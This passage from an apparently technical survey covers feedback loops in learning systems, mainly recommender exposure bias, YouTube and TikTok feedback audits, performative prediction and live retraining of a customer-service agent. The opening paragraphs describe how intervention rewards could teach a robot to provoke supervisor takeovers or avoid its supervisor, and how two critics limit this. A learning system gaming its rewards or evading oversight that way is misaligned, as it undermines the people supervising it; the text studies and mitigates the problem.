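The basic form of COACH avoids the cycle, because praise for returning reinforces only the return. The version that ran on the robot spreads each piece of feedback over earlier actions to speed up learning, which brings back some of the risk. An ordinary reward of +1 loses 5% of its weight for each step back, and the robot took about 30 steps a second, so an action one second earlier still receives about 0.2. A large reward of +4 fades so slowly that the same action receives almost all of it. If the robot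 strayed a second before it returned, the praise would reinforce the straying too.

Q-OIL's bonus for corrected steps could have a similar effect. Where a penalty for takeovers teaches a robot to avoid its supervisor, a bonus may teach it to get into trouble so that the supervisor will step in. The risk comes from the critic, the part of the learning system that estimates the total future reward from each action. An ordinary critic updates its estimate toward

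$$r + b + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus if a person was in control and 0 otherwise, and $Q(s',a')$ is the critic's own estimate for the next step. Since that estimate includes any bonuses still to come, the action just before a takeover gets credit for the whole takeover.

With Q-OIL's standard settings of $b = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonuses from a 20-step takeover add about 0.45 to the estimated value of the mistake that provoked it, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

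Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use two critics. The task critic, $Q_{\text{task}}$, never sees the bonus, and updates toward $r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, updates toward

$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

It adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic to estimate future reward. Each corrected step gains 0.025, and the mistake before the takeover gains nothing.

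The researchers compared the two designs on a 20-by-20 grid, where a learner had to reach a goal with help from an unreliable expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the policy got stuck. With two critics, their estimates rose steadily toward the goal. On the simulated arm, the two-critic version worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

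Separate critics don't completely confine the bonus to corrected steps, because a neural network that raises its estimate for one corrected step also raises it for similar steps, some of which may come before takeovers. The bonus also goes to every corrected step, even when the person moved the robot further from its goal. Q-OIL relies on the task reward to outweigh those mistakes as training continues, and on people intervening less as the robot improves.

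## What recommender systems learn from what they showed

A recommender system picks films, songs, products or videos for each user from a catalog too large to browse. Its log records what people played, bought, rated or rejected, and developers train the next version on that log. People mostly react to what the system shows them, so much of the log is feedback on the system's own earlier choices. If the system never showed someone a film, the log usually contains no reaction to it from that person.

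A missing interaction does harm only when training treats it as information. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) attributes exposure bias to recommenders that treat items they never showed as items the user doesn't want. If a service has never shown Ana a documentary, she probably hasn't watched one there. A model that counts this as a lack of interest will rank documentaries even lower for her, and the next log will again contain no sign that she might like them.

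### What listeners thought of random songs

To find out what a log leaves out, researchers need ratings of items that neither the system nor the user selected. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) used such ratings, which they collected in 2006 from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their station played next. The researchers asked each volunteer to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same people had already entered on their own.

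Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. In the roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed well, so the volunteers hadn't simply become harsher.

The team used 400 of the volunteers to estimate how likely an opinion was to end up in the log, depending on how many stars $v$ the listener would give:

$$\mu_v = \frac{P(\text{rating is in the log and equals } v)}{P(\text{listener would give } v)}$$

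The numerator comes from the log and the denominator from the random songs. The resulting probabilities were 1.4% for one star, 1.1% for two, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. With those probabilities, a listener whose opinions were spread evenly from one star to five would leave a log in which two-thirds of the ratings were five stars.

About 94% of the listeners said they rated songs they loved "very often", 78% said so of songs they hated, and 37% of songs that left them neutral. If those reports were accurate, hated songs should have been logged nearly as reliably as loved ones, but a five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be logged as a one-star opinion. This is probably because the stations rarely played songs their listeners would hate. If so, exposure explains most of the gap, although self-reports are weak evidence of how much.

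The bias made predictions much less accurate. Marlin and colleagues trained a standard model on about 218,000 ratings that users had chosen to enter, and its predictions for random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. A model that also used the five probabilities above was off by 0.71. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to the ratings users had chosen to enter but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs.

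The model needed the random ratings from those 400 people to work well. When it could adjust the probabilities using the log, it still beat the uncorrected model but did much worse than with the measured values. It tended to treat nearly every missing rating as a two.

### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Developers who know how likely the system was to show an item to each user can correct for exposure with inverse propensity weighting, also called inverse propensity scoring. For example, a film might appeal to 50 of 100 users. A recommender that guesses tastes well shows it to 90% of those 50 and to 10% of the others. The log then contains 45 likes and 5 dislikes, so it looks as though 90% of people like the film.

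Each like came from a user who had a 0.9 chance of seeing the film, so it counts as $1/0.9$ users, and the 45 likes represent 50 users. Each dislike came from a user who had a 0.1 chance, so it counts as 10 users, and the 5 dislikes also represent 50. The corrected share of likes is 50 in 100, which is the true share.

To see why this works in general, let $y_u$ be 1 if user $u$ would like the film and 0 if not, let $o_u$ be 1 if the system showed it to them, and let $p_u$ be the probability that it would. The estimate for $n$ users is

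$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} \frac{o_u\, y_u}{p_u}$$

Since $o_u$ equals $p_u$ on average, the two cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} \frac{p_u\, y_u}{p_u} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} y_u$$

Developers can weight a model's prediction errors in the same way, so that training reduces the error for all users, not just those who saw the item.

The weights help only if they reflect what determined exposure. A developer who knew only that the film reached half of all users would give every reaction a weight of 2, count 90 likes and 10 dislikes, and get 90% again. A recommender that chooses partly by chance can record the exact probability of each choice, whereas a company that counts complaints has no such record of its users' reporting rates. But many datasets don't include exposure probabilities, so researchers must estimate them. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables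 in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) discusses cases where something outside the data affects both who sees an item and who likes it. One response is to assume that the true exposure probability lies within a certain range of the estimate and train the model to do well under the worst case in that range.

Weighting can't help where the propensity is zero. If the example also included 20 users to whom the system would never show the film, their weight would be $1/0$, and there would be no reactions to weight. Between 50 and 70 of the 120 users might like the film, depending on how many of the 20 do, so the true share lies between 42% and 58%. A longer log from the same system won't narrow that range.

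*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) solves one special case. Many services never recommend the same item to a user twice, so an item's propensity drops to zero after it is first recommended. The method fills in the later periods with the user's reaction from the period when the item was still eligible, assuming that tastes stay the same. It can't do this for an item that was never eligible.

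Small propensities cause a different problem, high variance. Suppose the recommender has misjudged the 50 people who would like the film, and each has only a 1% chance of seeing it. There is a 61% chance that none of them sees it, which makes the estimate 0%. If one of them sees it, that like counts as 100 users and the estimate is 100%. If two do, it is 200%. The estimates average to the correct 50% over many repetitions, but a company has only one log. A person with propensity $p$ who would like the film adds $(1-p)/p$ to the variance of the estimated number of likes. This amount is 0.11 for a propensity of 0.9, 9 for 0.1, and 99 for 0.01.

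### Testing on random recommendations

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding part of the log and checking how well the model predicts it. This favors models that resemble the one that produced the log. Suppose ten heavily promoted films account for 80% of the clicks in a log but only 10% of what people would enjoy. Model A correctly predicts 90% of the reactions to those ten films and 40% of the reactions to everything else. Model B correctly predicts 80% and 60%, respectively. A scores higher on the log, 80% to 76%, but B scores higher when the films are weighted by what people would enjoy, 62% to 45%.

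In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) found reversals of this kind in real datasets, where a small minority of overexposed items could overturn a comparison that held for most of the data. They propose sorting the feedback into groups with similar estimated propensities and evaluating models within each group, which is less sensitive to noise than giving every reaction its own weight. They tested this method on two datasets with ratings of random items, Yahoo's songs and Coat. Its rankings of models agreed with the rankings on random items better than the usual test's rankings did, by 14% for Yahoo and 40% for Coat.

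Schnabel and colleagues used propensity weighting in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) to correct for users' choices of what to rate, and Krauth and colleagues treat it as a standard method for a recommender that trains only once. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) tested it on KuaiRand, a public dataset from the video app Kuaishou that includes both ordinary logs and reactions to videos the app inserted at random. The researchers trained models on the ordinary logs and tested them on the random videos. Inverse propensity weighting and two other corrections beat the uncorrected models, and the paper's own method, CaseRec, did better still. The corrections therefore help with real users' reactions as well as simulated ones, at least on this app.

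### Does retraining make users more alike?

Developers retrain recommenders regularly, so each version influences the data that trains the next. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this with 100 artificial users whose true tastes they knew. At every step, new items appeared and each user chose one item, favoring those near the top of the recommendations. The researchers ran the simulation two ways, training each algorithm once after 50 steps or retraining it at every step after the tenth.

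They paired each user with the user the algorithm rated most similar and measured the pair's overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If two people chose ten items each, with four in common, their index is 4/16, or 25%. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each algorithm with an ideal recommender that had full information about everyone's tastes.

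After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. With constant retraining, it kept growing for every algorithm except random recommendation, and users didn't get correspondingly better items. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to overlap the most. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the overlap and gave users better items.

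In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and found that the conclusion depended on a single line of code. When they paired users by their true tastes, which stay fixed, instead of by the algorithm's current estimate of them, two of the algorithms made users *less* alike than ideal recommendations would. These were matrix factorization, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices, and content filtering, which matches items' attributes to a user's profile.

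Both measures are reasonable, but an algorithm gives similar recommendations to people it classifies as similar, so the original pairs would overlap heavily even if the algorithm had estimated their tastes wrongly. The rebuilt version tests whether people who should share items do. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and again found more overlap than under ideal recommendations. The replication doesn't undermine that result, because it doesn't depend on how one identifies similar users.

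A comparison with an ideal recommender can't separate the effect of the feedback loop from the limitations of the algorithm. Krauth and colleagues isolated the loop by training the same algorithm on ratings of its own recommendations and, separately, on ratings of random items. In a simulation fitted to MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, training on its own recommendations made the algorithm recommend more similar items to different users. In a version of Chaney's simulation, it made the recommendations less similar, so feedback can't have caused their similarity there.

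The loop hurt accuracy more consistently. In both simulations, an algorithm that learned from its own recommendations predicted ratings of random items less accurately than one that used Krauth and colleagues' correction. Training on random items usually worked best. In another simulation, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82.

Recommendations can affect the variety of one shopper's purchases differently from the variety across a whole market. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase histories from 2,191 people to simulate two years of shopping, with monthly retraining. The simulations varied how often shoppers followed recommendations, from never to always. As shoppers followed them more often, individual diversity rose for every algorithm, while collective diversity fell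 for nearly all of them.

These findings are compatible because the study measured how evenly purchases were spread. For example, suppose 100 shoppers each buy a different favorite product nine times and vitamins once. If recommendations lead them all to buy their favorite and vitamins five times each, every shopper's purchases become more even, but vitamins go from a tenth of all sales to half, and no shopper has discovered anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues likewise attribute most of the rise in individual diversity to repeat purchases of a few popular items.

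Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the algorithm. With LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items, the average overlap between shoppers rose by up to 110%. With NeuMF, the most accurate of the algorithms, the overlap fell by up to 33%, and collective diversity ended up about the same as it would have been without recommendations.

The simulated shoppers ignored prices and brands. The study also didn't vary how often the algorithms retrained, so it can't show how much retraining adds to the effect of recommendations. However, Barlacchi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment on a retail site (Lee and Hosanagar, 2018) that found the same split between individual and collective diversity among real shoppers.

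### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Users can also reject a recommendation, which is a correction triggered directly by the system's failure. YouTube lets viewers dislike a video, remove it from their watch history, mark a recommendation "Not interested", or select "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested these controls with 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022.

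The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback. In a control group it sent nothing, and another group didn't get the button. Research assistants then judged about 44,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a video someone had rejected and one YouTube later recommended to that person. If the two were too similar, the later one counted as a bad recommendation.

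Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented, compared with the control group:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Most recommendations were unrelated to the rejected video even without any user control. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates, using a model trained on the assistants' judgments, that about 2.3% of later recommendations in the control group were bad. If the 43% reduction applied there too, the best user control would lower this to 1.3%.

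YouTube objected, in a statement quoted by The Independent, that the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". The company said its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair criticism of the word "bad". Someone who rejects one horror clip may be tired of horror or may only have disliked that clip, and Mozilla acknowledges that a single rejection needn't suppress a whole topic. But the objection doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because people in the control group pressed the same button for the same sorts of reasons. The differences therefore show what the feedback changed.

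The percentages may not hold for YouTube's users in general, because the participants had volunteered for a project about unwanted recommendations and only 6,147 of them rejected any video during the experiment.

Volunteers with the extension's extra button also complained more often, giving feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded people who gave feedback more than 50 times, which left rates of 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos. Giving feedback on a recommendation took one click with the new button and at least two with YouTube's own controls.

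### How far a rejection generalizes

Mozilla's data show that rejections generalized somewhat beyond the channel that provoked them. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video and 2.3% were similar to it, so at least four-fifths of the similar ones came from other channels. "Don't recommend channel" cut recommendations from the rejected channel to about 0.1% and was also the most effective option against similar videos from other channels. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may treat it as a broader signal of dislike, or that people who see fewer such videos also click on fewer of them, which gradually changes YouTube's estimate of their interests.

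YouTube doesn't publish how it uses a rejection, but a simple recommender shows why the effect spreads. Many systems describe each user by a list of numbers $\theta$ and each item $i$ by another list $\beta_i$, and score the item by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, written $\theta \cdot \beta_i$. A basic training step after a rejection of item $i$ moves $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\beta_i$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The score of any other item $j$ then changes by

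$$-\eta\,(\beta_i \cdot \beta_j)$$

so the more an item has in common with the rejected one, the more its score falls.

If the two numbers stand for horror and interviews, an interview with a horror director is $(1,1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, rejecting it lowers the score of another such interview by 0.2, but it also lowers the scores of a horror film, $(1,0)$, and an interview with a chemist, $(0,1)$, by 0.1 each. One click doesn't show which feature the viewer disliked. If watching a video has an equal and opposite effect, watching one horror film afterwards returns the score of horror films to where it was before the rejection.

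The reason for a rejection matters too. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) notes that platforms usually have separate actions for flagging an item as unwanted and reporting it as harmful. Yet it identifies KuaiRand as the only known public dataset that records such explicit negative feedback separately. Outside researchers therefore mostly have to test the feedback buttons themselves.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts to test ways of removing a topic from YouTube's recommendations. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one political or antireligious topic, then repeated a single strategy 40 times. Clicking "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage removed 88% of such recommendations there on average, while "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. No strategy significantly reduced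 the topic among the suggestions beside a playing video. Mozilla had also found a weaker effect there, perhaps because the current video is such a strong clue to what the viewer might watch next.

In this audit, the effect of "Not interested" extended well beyond the channels that an account had clicked on. At the end, the homepage had no videos on the topic from those channels, and videos on the topic from other channels made up at most 10% of it. After "Don't recommend channel", the clicked channels had nearly disappeared from the homepage, but videos on the topic from other channels still made up 16% to 24% of it.

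Mozilla's experiment had ended only two months earlier, and "Not interested" was the weakest control in it. The results may differ because the button was used differently. Volunteers who rejected anything did so about five times on average, on any subject, and otherwise watched as usual. The automated accounts had a short history on a single topic, rejected that topic repeatedly, and watched nothing else in the meantime. Neither team assigned users different numbers of clicks, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a broad signal such as "Not interested" has little effect until it is repeated, while a specific instruction such as a channel block works at once but leaves more of the topic in the recommendations.

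Real viewers seem to have had an experience closer to Mozilla's. In a survey by Liu, Wu and Resnick, people who had used the controls against unwanted videos rated "Don't recommend channel" 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and "Not interested" 3.4. About 44% of respondents hadn't known that "Not interested" existed. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users try to influence their feeds, participants used explicit feedback most, though some found that platforms responded slowly or ineffectively.

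The newest audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), examines how long a correction lasts on TikTok's mobile app. The researchers ran automated accounts that each followed a topic, such as cooking, fitness or sports betting. An account first watched everything on its topic for 200 videos, and the researchers then copied its history to several new accounts. For the next 200 videos, half of the new accounts skipped the topic, while the other half watched videos on it and then marked them "Not interested". Both approaches reduced the number of videos shown on the topic, and the button usually reduced it more than skipping did.

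For the last 200 videos, some of the accounts stopped objecting and began to watch the topic again, while their copies kept objecting as a comparison. Many of the feeds of the accounts that switched soon filled up with the topic, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. This suggests that the system weighs a rejection against later behavior and doesn't treat it as a standing instruction. It doesn't show that TikTok forgets a rejection, because the accounts also supplied new evidence of interest. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date, so the exact results may not last.

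A viewer trying to give up gambling would want the rejection to hold even after a lapse, while someone merely bored with cooking videos might be glad to see them return. But if TikTok had removed a topic completely, its propensity would have been zero and the feed could not have detected a change of mind. Kaplan and colleagues limited the period of objections to 200 videos partly because too much negative feedback might have left their accounts with no videos on the topic to watch in the final phase.

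## Retraining on data the previous version produced

When people act on a model's predictions, their actions can change the data that the next version learns from, as happens when a recommender retrains on its own log. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that sends everyone down the same quiet road fills it with traffic. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and study when repeated retraining converges.

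They write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that appears once people use that model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a data point $z$, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brought about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both the prediction and the outcome. Developers rarely know how the outcome will respond, so they can't simply search for the model with the lowest risk. They usually deploy a model, collect data, and fit the next model to that data:

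$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

### A stable model need not be the best

In the paper's example, a model predicts a coin toss from a feature $x$, which is either 1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, while the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. The true probability therefore depends partly on the model's prediction, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly.

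When $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $x = 1$, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. It predicts heads with a probability of 75%, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.33$. It predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads 77% of the time. Although the optimal model is overconfident, its mean squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because its overconfidence makes the coin more lopsided and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining on the optimal model's data would move $\theta$ to 0.27, and further retraining would move it toward 0.25.

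"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. A bank could make its forecasts more accurate by charging doubtful borrowers so much that nearly all of them default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much a change in the model can change the data. If two models' parameters differ by 1, the data they bring about differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The curvature $\gamma$ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upward away from its minimum, so a high $\gamma$ means that the data determine the best model precisely. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or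 the data change. With a high $\beta$, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where it never does. They also show that the stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak, provided the loss can't change too quickly with the data.

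### A caution setting that chases its own results

Suppose a company sets its assistant's caution on a scale from 0 to 1. Each month it resets caution to the level of trouble it observed the month before, and trouble falls by 0.8 for each unit of caution:

$$c_{t+1} = 1 - 0.8\,c_t$$

Starting from 0, caution goes to 1, 0.2, 0.84, 0.33 and 0.74, and settles near 0.56. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before. The company predicts trouble with a squared loss, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the theorem are both 2. The condition is then $\varepsilon < 1$, which is met because $\varepsilon$ is 0.8.

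With 1.2 in place of 0.8, there is still a level of caution that retraining would leave unchanged, 0.45, but retraining from a nearby level moves further away from it. Starting from 0.5, caution goes to 0.4, 0.52, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.34. The swings grow until they reach the ends of the scale, and the company then alternates between no caution and full caution.

Moving caution only halfway to the new level each month would fix this. From 0.5, caution would go to 0.45 and stay there. Half steps work because trouble falls when caution rises, so each overshoot leads to a correction in the opposite direction. They wouldn't help with an equally strong self-fulfilling prediction, because every step would go in the same direction.

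The example leaves out the complaints that real users make about excessive caution. Its stable level of 0.56 isn't a sensible target in itself, since full caution would cut trouble to 0.2 and the rule doesn't weigh trouble against the downside of refusing useful requests. The example also assumes that the company observes all the trouble. If users report only half of it, the rule becomes $0.5 - 0.4c$ and caution settles at 0.36. Reported trouble is then also 0.36, which looks like an improvement, but actual trouble has risen from 0.56 to 0.71.

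### When a warning prevents the event it predicts

The company in the example also forgets why it raised caution. Once a correction stops the failure, the next month's data no longer contain it, so nothing teaches a version trained only on those data to avoid it.

Hospitals face a serious form of this problem. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive with a certain warning sign, and 400 of them would need intensive care if nobody treated them early. A model trained on past records estimates their risk at 40%. Staff give early treatment to everyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more, and this prevents three-quarters of the bad outcomes, so only 100 of these patients need intensive care. A model retrained on that year's records estimates the risk at 10%, so staff don't treat the next year's patients early, and 400 need intensive care. The next retrained model estimates the risk at 40% again, and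 staff resume early treatment. As this cycle repeats, every second year 300 patients need intensive care that early treatment would have prevented.

Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which an event happens only when its predicted probability is below one half. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that doctors create the same kind of jump when they treat patients above a fixed risk threshold. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the prediction decides whether a patient gets treatment, so no finite $\varepsilon$ can describe the response and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

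The model also looks less accurate the more patients its alarms keep out of intensive care. Before the hospital used it, 40% of the patients it would have flagged went on to need intensive care. Afterwards, only 10% of flagged patients did, so nine in ten alarms look false. Someone who judged the model by its accuracy on new patients might switch it off.

Some schools and job centers use predictions to decide whom to help. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies German job centers that offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. It proves a limit on how much worse a model can do in the whole population than in the sample it learned from,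 and that limit loosens as the model changes more people's outcomes. Helping more people can therefore weaken what the data guarantee, although a looser worst-case limit doesn't show that actual errors grow.

One remedy is to record whether staff treated each patient and have the model predict what would happen without treatment. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for loans, where a bank could predict default at a given interest rate. But if staff treat everyone the model flags, the new records won't include similar patients who went untreated, so the hospital has to rely on older records.

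A written rule that stops a language model's failure also stops the complaints about it. The next model can still learn the right behavior if developers train it on complete sessions, which contain many correct answers. If they train it only on the latest corrections, the failure may return as soon as someone deletes the rule.

### Keeping old failures

Developers can keep the old failures and train on them alongside the new ones, but pooling the data isn't enough. If the hospital adds each year's records to the original ones without noting who received treatment, the estimated risk falls to 25% after one year of treatment and 17.5% after three. The alarms still stop, two years later than they would have without the original records.

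The records need to include the conditions under which each outcome occurred. For a hospital, that means the treatment. For an assistant, it means the request, the tools and instructions it had at the time, and the rule that made the answer wrong. With that information, an old failure can remain a good example even after the company changes its policy. For example, an agent that offered a refund after 40 days was wrong under a 30-day limit. If the company later extends the limit to 60 days, training on the case still teaches the agent to follow a 30-day limit when its instructions contain one. Without the instructions, training on the same case would teach it to refuse a refund that customers are now entitled to.

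Unrecorded changes in the world can also make old data outdated. A tax threshold may rise, a new treatment may make a disease less dangerous, or a tool may start returning dates in a different format. Feedback on a model's behavior can become outdated even if the facts don't change. Praise for a dog's detour, for example, became harmful once the dog knew the shorter route. Developers can check whether feedback still applies by running the old request through the current model and judging the new answer.

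Many old failures are more useful as tests than as training examples. A test that the model passes leaves the model unchanged, and the test will reveal the failure if a later version relearns it, even if no user has complained about it for a year.

### Which signals survive strong feedback

The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues requires the model's influence to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is strong. He assumes that the average outcome for an item $x$ is

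$$a\,f^*(x) + b\,h(x)$$

where $h$ is the deployed model's prediction and $f^*$ is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Retraining with a squared loss turns the prediction $f_t$ into $f_{t+1} = a f^* + b f_t$.

Suppose the time people spend on a video depends 10% on its quality and 90% on how prominently the platform displayed it, which depends on the platform's own prediction. Even if the first predictions are unrelated to quality, each retraining removes 10% of the remaining error. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original error is left, and the predictions closely follow quality.

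If the size of $b$ is 1 or more, retraining no longer converges by itself. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. A penalty of strength $\delta$ divides each update by $1+\delta$, so retraining converges as long as the size of $b$ is less than $1+\delta$. In the caution example with $b = -1.2$, a penalty of 0.5 changes the rule to $(1 - 1.2c)/1.5$, and the swings shrink again. Caution settles at 0.37 instead of 0.45 because the penalty pulls it toward zero. That change matters for a caution setting, although a uniform change of scale does no harm when the predictions only rank videos.

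The company could also calculate the stable level directly. The first three settings were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.52, so the second change was $b = -1.2$ times the first, and the stable level is $0.5 - 0.1/(1 + 1.2)$, or about 0.45. Hardt proves that this works in general if $b$ stays constant and the measurements are exact. With noisy data, two small changes would give a poor estimate.

The reassuring result about quality depends on the model influencing every item equally. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and video A has a quality of 1.0 and $b = 0.5$. Video B has a lower quality, 0.8, but a higher $b$, also 0.8, perhaps because its viewers follow recommendations more readily. Retraining settles on 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's formulas allow for this.

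Retraining can remove the peculiarities of earlier versions without removing those of the people who give feedback, so a stable signal isn't necessarily a good one. If users prefer flattering answers to blunt ones, whichever model wrote them, the retrained model will learn that preference. Its training data will also reflect any lasting tendency among users to report crashes and overlook bad advice.

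Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models trained partly on text written by earlier versions. If a tenth of each new training set is real text and the rest comes from the latest model, 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds. Suppose the developer instead keeps all the data, starting with a pool as large as one round's additions, and adds real and generated text in the same proportion each round. Then 81% of the error remains after ten rounds, because the old generated text preserves old mistakes. This slower improvement is a reason to discard a model's unchecked outputs. A verified repair adds information from outside the model, so it helps reduce the error as real text does.

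### How many deployments it takes, and how sure one can be

A large platform can collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but may deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo therefore count deployments. They let the developer pick at random from a list of models for each use, and call the mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the combined data. For a convex loss, a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerance of $\tau$, they find a stable mixture in roughly

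$$d\,\log(1/\tau)$$

deployments, however strongly or abruptly the model affects the data. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles this number, whereas earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of $1/\tau$. They also prove that, in the worst case and at high accuracy, no method can do much better. A credit score with ten parameters could benefit. For a language model with billions of parameters, the factor $d$ alone makes the number useless, and the loss isn't convex anyway.

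A stable mixture of predictions can still be a terrible way to treat patients. In the example where the event happens if the prediction is below one half, the developer can reach stability by predicting exactly 50% half the time and slightly less the rest of the time. Half the patients then receive treatment and stay well, while the others go untreated and fall ill. The mixture is stable because no single prediction fits the combined records better than 50%.

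Random errors from one round also carry over into the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, split the error of each new model into the current round's sampling error and the error inherited from the model that produced the data. Ordinary confidence intervals include only the sampling error. In the caution example with a factor of 0.8, suppose each month's measurement of trouble has a standard error of 0.05. Each month inherits 64% of the previous month's variance, so the standard error of the caution setting eventually reaches 0.083. A 95% confidence interval calculated with 0.05 would contain the stable level only 76% of the time.

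To widen the interval correctly, a team must know how strongly the model affects the data. Gao and colleagues estimate this by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the resulting data. They tested the approach on simulated data, on a simulation based on a study of schoolchildren, and on a system that chooses which language model answers each request and learns from the answers it selects. In all three, ordinary intervals could miss the stable point far more often than they should.

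### CARE: five rounds of repairs in live customer service

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that learned from its own failures while serving real customers. The food-delivery company Meituan wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, built on the open model Gemma. The team first trained the new model on past customer-service conversations from GPT-5.4. Between July and October 2026, the new model handled part of the traffic in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong, while GPT-5.4 handled the rest. The team retrained the new model five times.

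In CARE, an outside frontier model continuously screens the agent's conversations, without relying on complaints, and selects some for closer study: the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones, and a sample of those that look fine or belong to rare types, so that the system can also find unexpected failures. An independent reviewer must confirm each failure before the system diagnoses its cause. If the cause is a broken tool or an unclear instruction, engineers fix it and the model doesn't train on the case, since it would only learn to work around the defect.

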